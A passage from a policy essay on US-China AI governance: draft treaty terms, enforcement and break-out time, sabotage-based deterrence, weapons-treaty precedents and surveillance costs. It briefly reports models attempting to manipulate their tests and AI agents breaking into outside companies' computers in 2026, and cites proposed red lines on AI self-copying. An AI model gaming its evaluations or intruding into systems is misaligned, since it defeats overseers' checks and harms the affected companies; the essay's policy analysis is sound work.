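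However, a hidden cluster has to be discovered before it exceeds the limit, and the time available depends on how strict the limit is. A large cluster could break the draft treaty's ban within hours but would need months to reach Aguirre's cap. Sacks's objection is therefore much stronger against a strict limit than a loose one.

Wagman proposes that governments agree beforehand on warning signs, and on which kinds of work to slow or pause when one appears, instead of negotiating a permanent limit on the speed of AI development. The signs might include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models making more sophisticated attempts to manipulate their tests, or an unusual jump in a developer's use of computing power.

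This might be the easiest kind of deal to sign, because neither country gives up anything until a warning appears. Agreeing that a warning has appeared would be harder. Even with Anthropic's internal data, METR could give only a wide range for how much the company's progress had sped up, and American and Chinese inspectors are unlikely to get that kind of access to companies in each other's countries. AI's growing share of the research at Anthropic is arguably already a warning of the first kind, and neither government has slowed anything in response.

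Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will never accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions, which they call throttling, to win a deal that limits both countries.

Such a threat gives China a reason not to race, but it doesn't make second place more acceptable, and China can make threats too. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told NDTV that China could restrict exports of rare earths, which are used in missiles and drones, and that American data centres depend on many Chinese components. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China responded the next month with sweeping controls on rare earths. Both governments then shelved their measures, according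 to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

A threat would probably work better if it came with an offer. The United States could, for example, let China buy advanced chips for data centres that both countries' inspectors monitored. That would give China something it can't get by racing, but it would also put more chips within China's reach if the deal collapsed.

Opponents in either country could describe a treaty with equal limits as a defeat for their side. Under the draft treaty, both countries could keep using their existing models, so American companies would keep the better ones. But Scher and colleagues list giving up the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan.

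### What Chinese officials and experts want

Chinese officials regularly call for cooperation on AI safety but object to American terms. When Amodei called for both a slowdown and tighter chip controls in one essay, China's Foreign Ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance. *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, was warmer. He told a defence conference in Beijing the same week that there was "a growing need" for cooperation, the Associated Press reports.

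China's leaders have their own reasons to worry about AI. Chen Yixin, the head of China's main spy agency, wrote in September that hostile users of AI could threaten the country's political and ideological security and attack its critical infrastructure. Much of this worry is about foreign enemies and the Communist Party's hold on power rather than an AI that nobody controls. Wagman's approach allows for such differences, since two governments can agree to prevent a catastrophe without agreeing about censorship.

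Some leading Chinese scientists also fear losing control of AI. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University joined Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others in calling for international "red lines", including that no AI should copy or improve itself without human approval or help people build weapons of mass destruction. Wagman's list of dangers is similar, which suggests that experts in the two countries could agree on what to prevent. It is hard to tell how much influence the Chinese scientists have over their government's policy.

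Americans like to cite Cold War nuclear coordination as a precedent, but Beijing draws a different lesson from it. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American advocate of a deal recalls that a Chinese counterpart replied "That did not end well for the Soviet Union" when told how long Washington and Moscow had taken to build up that coordination.

China also wants the United States to control its own companies first. Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state media, wrote before the September summit that substantive talks could begin only once the United States had shown that its safety rules worked equally well on its own AI companies.

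China and the United States have both been tightening control over their AI developers. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, says that China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and available only to approved users, while the United States has used export controls as a form of licensing. Each acted partly because it feared the other would use its models for cyberattacks. This control could still help a treaty, because a government can promise restraint only if it can make its companies obey.

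### Four kinds of institution

The United States and China each have a veto on the draft treaty's council, which could decide faster than two hundred governments could. Together, the two countries could put most of the world's AI chips under inspection. Scher and colleagues expect them to have enough influence to bring in nearly all other countries.

Those countries could only make recommendations, while the council could amend the treaty by agreement among its own members. A country that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its larger AI clusters and its chipmaking equipment. It is hard to see who would make the United States or China do this, so the rule would mainly bind other countries. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards, such as letting each country install a kill switch in the other's data centres.

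Taiwan needs separate treatment, since China claims it and it makes most of the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues propose copying the arrangement for Taiwan's nuclear plants. Taiwan isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A similar arrangement for AI might avoid a dispute over Taiwan's status, though Beijing would have to accept it.

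A United Nations agency would have the broadest legitimacy. In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI decided against recommending one at that point, though it thought states might need an agency with powers of inspection and enforcement if the risks grew. The General Assembly has since set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly dialogue on AI governance, but neither can carry out inspections. The United States objected even to the panel. If an agency depended on the Security Council for enforcement, any of the Council's permanent members could veto it.

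*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes using trade to put pressure on reluctant countries. An International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries and refuse to export AI chips to them. A few countries with large markets could start this before others joined, and each new member would make staying out more expensive.

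The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) puts pressure on countries with weak controls on money laundering by publishing lists of them, and banks then treat those countries with caution. More than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. Yet authorities seize very little laundered money, so governments can adopt rules without achieving much. Customs officers would also struggle to tell which goods had been made with AI. The proposal covers only civilian AI, so by itself it would not restrict military projects.

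In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2024), Klein and Patrick doubt that any single body will govern AI. They expect a looser set of overlapping institutions, some global and some limited to like-minded countries. One might build scientific consensus while another sets technical standards. This arrangement is easy to start and is roughly what exists today, but it has a serious weakness for a ban because a developer can move to whichever country has joined the fewest bodies.

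| Design | Speed | Reach | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China council | Fast once the two agree, but either can block changes | Most AI chips at the start, other countries through pressure | Low among countries with no vote |
| UN agency | Slow | Potentially every country | High |
| Certification backed by trade | Moderate, since a few large markets can begin | Grows with membership, weak against countries that can retaliate | Moderate, because one standard covers all members but the founders write it |
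| Overlapping bodies | Already under way | Patchy | Varies from body to body |

The UN's advisory body looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that only the G7 countries had joined all of them, while 118 countries, mostly in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, had joined none. The 118 countries own few AI chips, so a ban could begin without them, but it would have to include them before long because a forbidden project might move there.

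The council would offer poor countries access to monitored chips in return for accepting rules they hadn't written. A UN agency would give them a vote. Certification might be hardest on them, because they may lack the officials to pass an audit even if nobody there is training large models.

The council looks like the only design that could act quickly enough to stop superintelligence, provided that both governments want it to. It could also borrow from the other designs. The United States and the Soviet Union together drafted most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then took it to the UN General Assembly, which endorsed it. An AI treaty could take the same route, with certification used later to bring in reluctant countries.

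### What governments had agreed by December 2026

Diplomacy on AI sped up in the autumn of 2026, but none of its results limits anyone's training or research.

| Date in 2026 | Agreement or call | Who took part | What it binds them to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 26 | AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents | United States and China | Hold a further exchange by November and set up the channel |
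| September 29 | White House accord | US president and six companies | Nothing in law; the companies promise to meet regularly |
| November 9 | Paris Call | Six countries, ten companies and four other organisations | Nothing enforceable |
| November 19 | Talks in Shenzhen | Trump and Xi | No published obligations |
| November 23 | Call for a global framework within a year | UN Secretary-General António Guterres | Nothing |

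The September agreement came out of Xi's state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) show that both governments described it in nearly the same terms. Its American name, the Super Intelligence Dialogue, is misleading because Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI.

The United States and China agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but they did not specify which incidents would call for a message or what it should contain, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). By mid-November the channel was still not working and senior officials were contacting one another directly, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

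Three days after the September announcement, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord. It describes four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The accord does not specify who the auditor should be or what tests to use, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and executives from Microsoft, AMD and Palantir attended but did not sign (Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*).

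The accord's wording is weak. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies points out that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls. They say they "will" do only one thing, which is to meet regularly to work out standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Such an accord is unlikely to satisfy Chinese officials who want proof that American rules work on American companies.

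The Shenzhen talks took place on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had planned to talk with Vice Premier He Lifeng about safety protocols, standards for testing advanced models and the emergency channel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). The next day Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

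The Chinese version was more general. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to a Xinhua account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China also said both sides had promised more cooperation on AI, but that neither government announced a major breakthrough.

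That week, Trump told the assembled leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but he told Fox News that both presidents wanted moderate safety rules and would work on them together. These statements could be consistent if Trump would accept a deal between two governments but not a world body. That would favour a council over a UN agency.

On the day of the talks, the United States also began requiring licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The new rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in other countries' data centres, and China threatened countermeasures. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that safety talks had probably become less likely, because Chinese officials could see the Trump administration fighting over chips and no longer knew whom to talk to.

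The Paris Call has a different problem. The United States and China did not sign it, and neither did Google, Meta or any Chinese company. The six countries that signed are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) lists the ten companies that signed, among them Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The British and Japanese prime ministers joined the discussion, but neither country signed. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states might choose different ways to oversee AI models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

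The signatories of the Paris Call promised a shared approach to testing advanced models, clearer responsibilities and early warnings of danger. Developers also promised to build in ways to shut their models down (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The French government announced no timetable or penalties, and the French safety group CeSIA said that the Call lacked a means of enforcement. The Call could still be a useful model for other countries, and it remains open to new signatories.

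Meanwhile, the United States and China are building separate blocs. In July China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members, including Russia and Pakistan. In November the United States and nine partners in its Pax Silica initiative, including Britain, India, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, promised to cooperate against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. China's Foreign Ministry responded that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings. Neither bloc limits AI development, and Pax Silica seems designed partly to keep technology away from China, so the blocs may make a common limit harder to agree on.

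UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants countries to agree on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, by late 2027. A Secretary-General can call meetings and apply public pressure, but cannot require any state to negotiate.

### What the public would accept

The American public supports restraint on AI much more than American policy does. In the spring of 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, surveyed 3,128 adults from Gallup's randomly recruited panel. When asked to choose, 80% wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% preferred the fastest possible development.

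The Future of Life Institute asked 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI that autumn, and 64% wanted nobody to build it, either ever or until it was proved safe. The institute campaigns for this, so its choice of questions deserves some caution. Both surveys came before the incidents of 2026.

Neither result measures support for Chinese inspectors in American data centres. People who favour caution in general may turn against a treaty once they hear what it requires, particularly if opponents describe it as a gift to China.

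The Chinese public seems less worried about AI than the American public. In a 2024 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, 83% of Chinese respondents expected AI products to do more good than harm, compared with 39% of Americans. The survey was online, and its Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the country's population. Public opinion also puts less pressure on China's government than on the US government, so a Chinese decision to sign an agreement would depend mostly on a small group of leaders.

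To ratify a treaty, an American president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, so Trump could not ratify one without their support. He could instead sign an executive agreement, which is quicker, but a later president could drop it. Chinese negotiators would have good reason to ask how long an American commitment would last.

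### Building up in stages

Scher and colleagues accept that no government was ready to sign their treaty when they wrote it in 2025, so an appendix describes a hypothetical six-stage path towards it. They do not present this path as a recommendation.

| Stage | Main steps | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. First declarations | The two leaders promise not to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure first; both countries start tracking chips | Some shared language on human control, but no such promise |
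| 2. Regular communication | Secure channels, yearly confidential reports on the most consequential systems, and notice before large training runs | Channel agreed in September, not working by mid-November |
| 3. Limits | Negotiations on the training ban, chips and research; trials of inspection methods | Not begun |
| 4. The treaty | The full agreement takes effect | Not begun |
| 5. Using the time | Research on making superintelligence safe, and preparation for its effects on society | Research under way, but without a halt |
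| 6. Superintelligence | Countries build it with safeguards in place | Not begun |

Starting with small steps suits an assurance game because each government can see whether the other keeps a small promise before it risks a larger one. Taking the first step also doesn't commit a government to the last, so even one that doubts the danger can take it.

Exchanging information can also be dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models an AI race in which competing teams can gain speed by taking less care. In the model, the danger tends to be greater when teams know how capable their rivals are, because a team that learns it is slightly behind has a strong reason to cut corners. The yearly reports in the second stage would cover what each country's systems can do, so they might make a race worse if no limit followed soon. It would be safer to exchange chip locations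 and notice of large training runs first, since these help show whether a rival is complying but reveal less about how good its models are.

The path also sets no dates for its stages. If the early stages took ten years, inspectors would have far more chips to check, and algorithms might be efficient enough to make small clusters dangerous. Governments might do better to test inspection methods now rather than in the third stage, because the tests take time and don't commit anyone to a ban.

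An incident channel is probably the quickest way for the two governments to test each other's good faith. They could agree to notify each other within a day of learning that an AI agent run from their own territory had broken into a company's computers in the other country. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents both broke into outside companies in 2026, so such a case is plausible. Neither government would give up much by agreeing, and each could partly check the other's compliance, because the attacked company might well notice the break-in.

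## Enforcing the rules on violators and holdout states

The treaty would need a way to stop members that cheat and countries outside it that begin building a dangerous AI. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the response starts with a written question and can escalate to an air strike on a data centre.

### The steps in the draft treaty

A government that suspected another of cheating would notify it and the Executive Council. The accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, allows ten days for an explanation, but the deadline here is shorter because AI develops faster.

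If the explanation is unconvincing, the accuser can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Once the council approves, the host country has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Meanwhile, foreign officials can watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both governments must accept the inspectors, and each country faces at most 20 of these visits a year.

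If the council found a violation, it could demand closer monitoring, make the country give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions". These range from cyberattacks on a project to seizing its chips or destroying them by military force. A country outside the treaty would already be unable to buy AI chips from members. If it still worked towards superintelligence, members could restrict its trade, freeze its assets, refuse visas and appeal to the UN Security Council. They would use force only after these steps, unless an emergency left no time.

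Any member could take protective action alone if it had "credible evidence", and the council would review the action afterwards. The attacker would have to announce its targets and its conditions for stopping, and could not use the attack to annex territory or overthrow a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues base all this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article covers cases where "an armed attack occurs", and it is hard to describe a training run as one. Members could agree among themselves to overlook this, but their agreement would not bind a country that never signed.

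Another weakness of the procedure is that the council approves challenge inspections by consensus, so the United States and China, where inspections matter most, could each block an inspection of their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. The two powers would still have inspectors at each other's declared sites, and spies elsewhere. But if one of them suspected a secret site and the other refused a visit, the accuser could respond only with sanctions, sabotage or force. Copying the convention's voting rule would remove this veto, if both countries could accept it.

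### Break-out time

Break-out time is how long a country that quits or starts cheating would need to build a dangerous system. Enforcement can work only if other countries can notice and respond within that time. Under the draft treaty, a complaint and an inspection would take about six days even if the council decided instantly. Sanctions usually take months or years to do economic damage.

The table uses 10²⁷ and 10²⁸ FLOP as examples of how much computation a dangerous system might need. It assumes that the chips are wired together and run at half speed with 16-bit numbers.

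| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP | Time to 10²⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6.4 years | 64 years |
| 100,000 | 7.7 months | 6.4 years |
| 1 million | 23 days | 7.7 months |
| 2 million | 12 days | 3.8 months |

China has roughly two million of the world's chips, and the United States has about seven times as many. A real break-out would take longer, because the country would have to connect chips in different places, prepare data and probably try several training runs. Better algorithms would reduce the time needed.

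The draft treaty leaves the chips in place so that people can keep using today's AI. Scher and colleagues accept that this shortens break-out time. If governments scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, and others would see it doing so. Scher and colleagues decided against this because they think strong inspection and a willingness to act would be enough. They also mention a compromise in which countries would keep important clusters in a third country, which could seize them if the owner withdrew from the treaty.

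The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran relied on removing equipment. Iran took out about two-thirds of its centrifuges and gave up most of its enriched uranium. This lengthened the time Iran needed to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. The United States left the deal in 2018, Iran expanded its programme again, and by 2024 American officials estimated the time at one or two weeks.

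A long break-out time helps only if other countries use it to act. North Korea expelled nuclear inspectors in December 2002 and tested its first bomb in October 2006. Other governments had nearly four years to stop it and spent much of that time negotiating.

### Would rivals sabotage a dangerous project anyway?

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that powerful countries would stop a rival's dangerous AI project even without a treaty. In their view, a country that built a superintelligence could dominate every other country if it had sole control, or destroy them if it lost control. Rivals would accept neither risk and would sabotage the project before it succeeded. No country would attempt such a project because it would expect to be sabotaged.

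Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, is named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, states would threaten pre-emptive attacks on rival AI projects, whereas the nuclear doctrine relies on the threat of retaliation. The attacks would start with covert sabotage and could escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and wider hostilities.

The threat of sabotage may not deter a country from starting an AI project, because losing the project may be no worse than never starting it. Political scientists at the RAND Corporation made this point in a critique that *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) quotes and answers. In the invented example of two rival countries, racing alone is worth 5 points at a 5% risk of catastrophe. If sabotage succeeds nine times in ten, racing is still worth half a point, while holding back is worth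 nothing. The threat deters the country only if the country also counts the wasted money or the danger of war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't deter, because it slows the project down and makes its owner spend money on defences. A country that continues regardless also shows its rivals what it intends.

Countries would also need to know what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AIs doing AI research with no people involved. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this is very late, and that a country could approach the line so gradually that no single step seemed to justify an attack. METR found that AI does a growing share of the research at Anthropic while people still direct it, which shows how this gradual approach might look. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can also deter. American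 generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and no country has tested where the limit is. But automated research happens inside a company's computers, so it would be harder to detect than a cyberattack that caused a national blackout.

Rivals would therefore have to rely on spying, which could raise false alarms or miss real advances. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and the United States mistaking this for a race to superintelligence. An advance can also be missed, as when DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because better algorithms had reduced the need for chips. A country might also spread its work across many sites, and the spying needed to find them could look like an attempt to steal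 the technology.

MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Developers could restore a copy of the model saved before the damage. In war games that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed AI development but never stopped it. There were only a few games, and the players had to guess how well sabotage would work.

The greatest danger is a war between nuclear powers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if companies learned to protect their projects from cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that the MAIM threat isn't credible, because neither country could carry it out without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the danger comes from the race itself and would exist without their proposal. That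 is partly true, but they also advise countries not to protect AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation, and weak defences would make the models easier to steal as well as to sabotage.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument, with China as the country that feels threatened. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that China would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. The chance that all three happen is therefore about 25%. The figures are personal guesses, but they show that a conclusion can be unlikely even when each step toward it seems likely.

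MIRI would draw the line earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres. Rivals could detect these activities more easily and would have longer to respond. This makes the threat of sabotage more believable, but it also brings MAIM close to MIRI's own draft treaty. Sabotage seems more useful as a last resort behind an agreed limit than as a substitute for one. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) rejects both approaches and proposes that the United States prepare to withstand whatever advanced AI brings.

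### What sabotage and force have achieved

Most precedents for attacking a dangerous technology come from Iraq and Iran. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger, secret programme that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. When Iraq obstructed later inspections, the United States and Britain bombed it in December 1998. The inspectors had left just before the bombing and did not return for almost four years. In 2003 the United States invaded, citing weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist. If a treaty lets each member act on its own "credible evidence", a state could make the same mistake.

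Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly built, destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges around 2010. MIRI says the worm probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and eight months later both countries were at war with Iran.

In that war, a country deliberately attacked commercial data centres in wartime for the first time, according to Asia Times' *What Iran's Amazon data center attacks reveal about modern war* (2026). On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* reports that debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The sites went offline, disrupting services such as banking and payments, according to *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE,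 Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026).

So a country doesn't need advanced weapons to disable a data centre, though doing so may harm many people who have nothing to do with AI. The attacks don't seem to have changed anyone's plans. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, argues that Iran tried and failed to create doubts about building AI infrastructure in the Emirates.

None of the countries attacked in these cases had nuclear weapons. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that sabotage has usually happened during wars, and that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation between the United States and China. Force might therefore stop a small holdout state, but it is much less credible against China, Russia or the United States. Barnett thinks pressure or threats could be enough to deal with a few uncooperative states, as long as those states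 didn't already have too many untracked chips.

### Four attempts to control weapons

Sanctions and force are meant for the rare cases in which a treaty fails. The main weapons treaties give some idea of how rare these cases might be.

| Treaty (year it took effect) | What it bans or limits | Main checks | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1970) | Nuclear weapons for all members but five | Inspectors, cameras and seals at nuclear sites | 191 countries joined; four others or former members have the bomb |
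| Biological Weapons Convention (1975) | Developing, making or storing biological weapons | No inspections | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme |
| START I (1994) and New START (2011) | Numbers of long-range nuclear weapons | Inspections, satellites and shared data | Both sides made large cuts; New START expired in 2026 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) | All chemical weapons | Routine inspections, and challenge inspections on request | Members destroyed their declared stocks, but Syria still used chemical weapons |

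The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the closest match for rules on chips, because a bomb needs rare materials that inspectors can count. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear sites with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea, still counted among its 191 parties, announced its withdrawal in 2003. Still, only nine countries have the bomb now, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have it by the 1970s. The treaty probably deserves some of the credit, along with American promises to defend allies. Its greatest weakness was in detecting undeclared work. Iraq hid its programme while inspectors regularly visited its declared sites.

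The Biological Weapons Convention shows the danger of restricting research without inspections. The Soviet Union helped to draft it, then employed tens of thousands of people in a secret weapons programme. Anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Whistleblowers can be valuable, but a large programme can run for some 15 years before one comes forward. Later talks on adding inspections failed, partly because of concerns about commercial secrets and biodefence, as War on the Rocks recounts.

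AI research may be even harder to find than past weapons programmes, as Scher notes, because it needs so little conspicuous equipment.

The START treaties show that enemies can accept intrusive checks. START I required the United States and the Soviet Union to share nearly all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights, along with any equipment needed to read it. Under New START, each side could conduct up to 18 inspections a year. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries could similarly share data about the work their chips do. But the START checks depended on political relations, and Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, during its war in Ukraine.

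The START treaties could also tolerate small errors. New START let each country deploy up to 1,550 warheads, so a few hidden missiles would hardly have changed the balance. But under the draft AI treaty, a couple of thousand hidden chips could break the ban. A much higher limit, such as Aguirre's, would make AI control more tolerant of small errors, as START was.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection of another member, a power that Scher and colleagues want to copy, but no member has ever used it. Governments probably fear that an inspection that found nothing would help a guilty country, or that the accused would demand one in return. Routine inspections have done better. By 2023, members had destroyed all of the more than 70,000 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared.

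Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, yet international investigators found that its air force used sarin and chlorine in 2017. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the U.S. Sometimes Supports International Treaty Enforcement* points out that the convention's members can do little more than recommend collective measures and refer serious cases to the Security Council. Russia, Syria's ally, had a veto there. The draft AI treaty has a similar weakness, because the United States or China could veto council action against a friendly country. Other members could still act alone, though, and might be more willing to if they believed the violation threatened them too.

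### Do treaties work in general?

Four treaties are too few to show which features make a treaty effective. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) looked for a pattern in 224 studies, 82 of which were detailed enough to combine statistically. The team searched about 24,000 records and analysed 53 treaties, according to a co-author interviewed in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work*.

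Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on security, human rights, the environment, humanitarian matters and the sea showed no significant benefit, and some may have done harm. Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design choice that seemed able to help. Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* describes enforcement as measures such as financial sanctions or expulsion from the treaty's institutions. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not linked to better results.

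This is limited evidence against a regime that depends on inspection. The analysis could include only treaties that researchers had studied statistically, and it is hard to know how countries would have behaved without them. The lack of a significant effect also doesn't prove that a treaty had no effect. And transparency in a human rights treaty may just mean that a government reports on itself, which is very different from foreign inspectors watching a data centre.

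The result on enforcement supports the threat of sanctions in the draft treaty, but it is little evidence for or against air strikes, which are a very different kind of penalty. The success of trade treaties suggests that cutting off access to chips might help enforce the rules, because a violator would quickly lose something valuable. Poirier and Hoffman also found tentative evidence that treaties work better when fewer countries negotiate them, which is a slight reason to begin with the United States and China.

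### How much failure an AI treaty could survive

Advocates of a worldwide ban think it must never fail. No weapons treaty has had to meet that standard. Israel probably built its first nuclear weapon before the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, but India, Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa built theirs afterwards. (South Africa later dismantled its bombs and joined the treaty.) That is four failures in 56 years, or one every 14 years on average. If an AI treaty failed at the same steady rate, the chance of no failure in t years would be e^(−t/14).

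| Length of the halt | Chance of no failure |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 49% |
| 20 years | 24% |
| 30 years | 12% |

The real odds could be much better or worse. AI projects may be easier to hide than nuclear weapons programmes, and algorithmic progress could make hiding them even easier. On the other hand, governments that truly feared extinction would presumably be less forgiving than powerful countries sometimes were towards new nuclear states. During the 1980s, for example, the United States kept sending aid to Pakistan despite signs that it was building a bomb, because it wanted Pakistan's help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan.

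Breaking a rule would also not necessarily lead to catastrophe. Scher and colleagues set their training limit cautiously, so a country could exceed it several times over and still not build a superintelligence. Other countries would then have a chance to respond before it tried a larger training run. If the limit were set just below the danger level, the first serious violation might cause a catastrophe.

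## What such control would cost, and what narrower rules could do

A government that could not tolerate a single failure might have to watch everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom explored this possibility in a paper about dangerous inventions of all kinds, well before chatbots made AI risk a mainstream worry.

### How much surveillance AI control needs

Bostrom (2019), in *The vulnerable world hypothesis*, suggests that once technology reaches a certain level, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it changes how it governs itself. At present, police can't reliably prevent acts that nearly everyone condemns, and no authority can reliably make states cooperate. Among billions of people, a few are always willing to cause destruction. If physics had allowed anyone to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, cities would probably not have lasted long under these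 conditions.

Bostrom's most extreme remedy is a "high-tech panopticon". Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones that sent encrypted video and sound to computers. If the software detected suspicious behaviour, officers would look at the recording and decide whether to step in. Bostrom calculated that if watching one person for a year cost about $140, watching the whole world would cost less than 1% of global output. At that price, watching today's 8.3 billion people would cost about $1.2 trillion a year.

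That figure leaves out the loss of privacy and the burden of mistakes. Even if the software wrongly flagged each person only once in ten years, officers would have to deal with about 2.3 million false alarms a day.

Bostrom did not recommend the tags for general use. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay about the paper, points out that Bostrom considered mass surveillance necessary only for certain dangers, such as a biological technique that would let one malicious person kill billions. Bostrom also wrote that the case for surveillance and global governance is only about as strong as the hypothesis is likely to be true.

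Bostrom distinguishes better policing of individuals from better governance of states, and controlling AI currently depends mostly on the latter. Only companies and governments can afford the training runs that worry people most. How far the monitoring would have to spread depends on how much hardware a dangerous system takes:

| Hardware needed | Whom inspectors would have to watch | Closest familiar practice |
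|---|---|---|
| A large data centre | A small number of companies and governments | Nuclear inspections |
| A few dozen AI chips | Many businesses, universities and rich individuals | Licensing of laboratories that handle dangerous germs |
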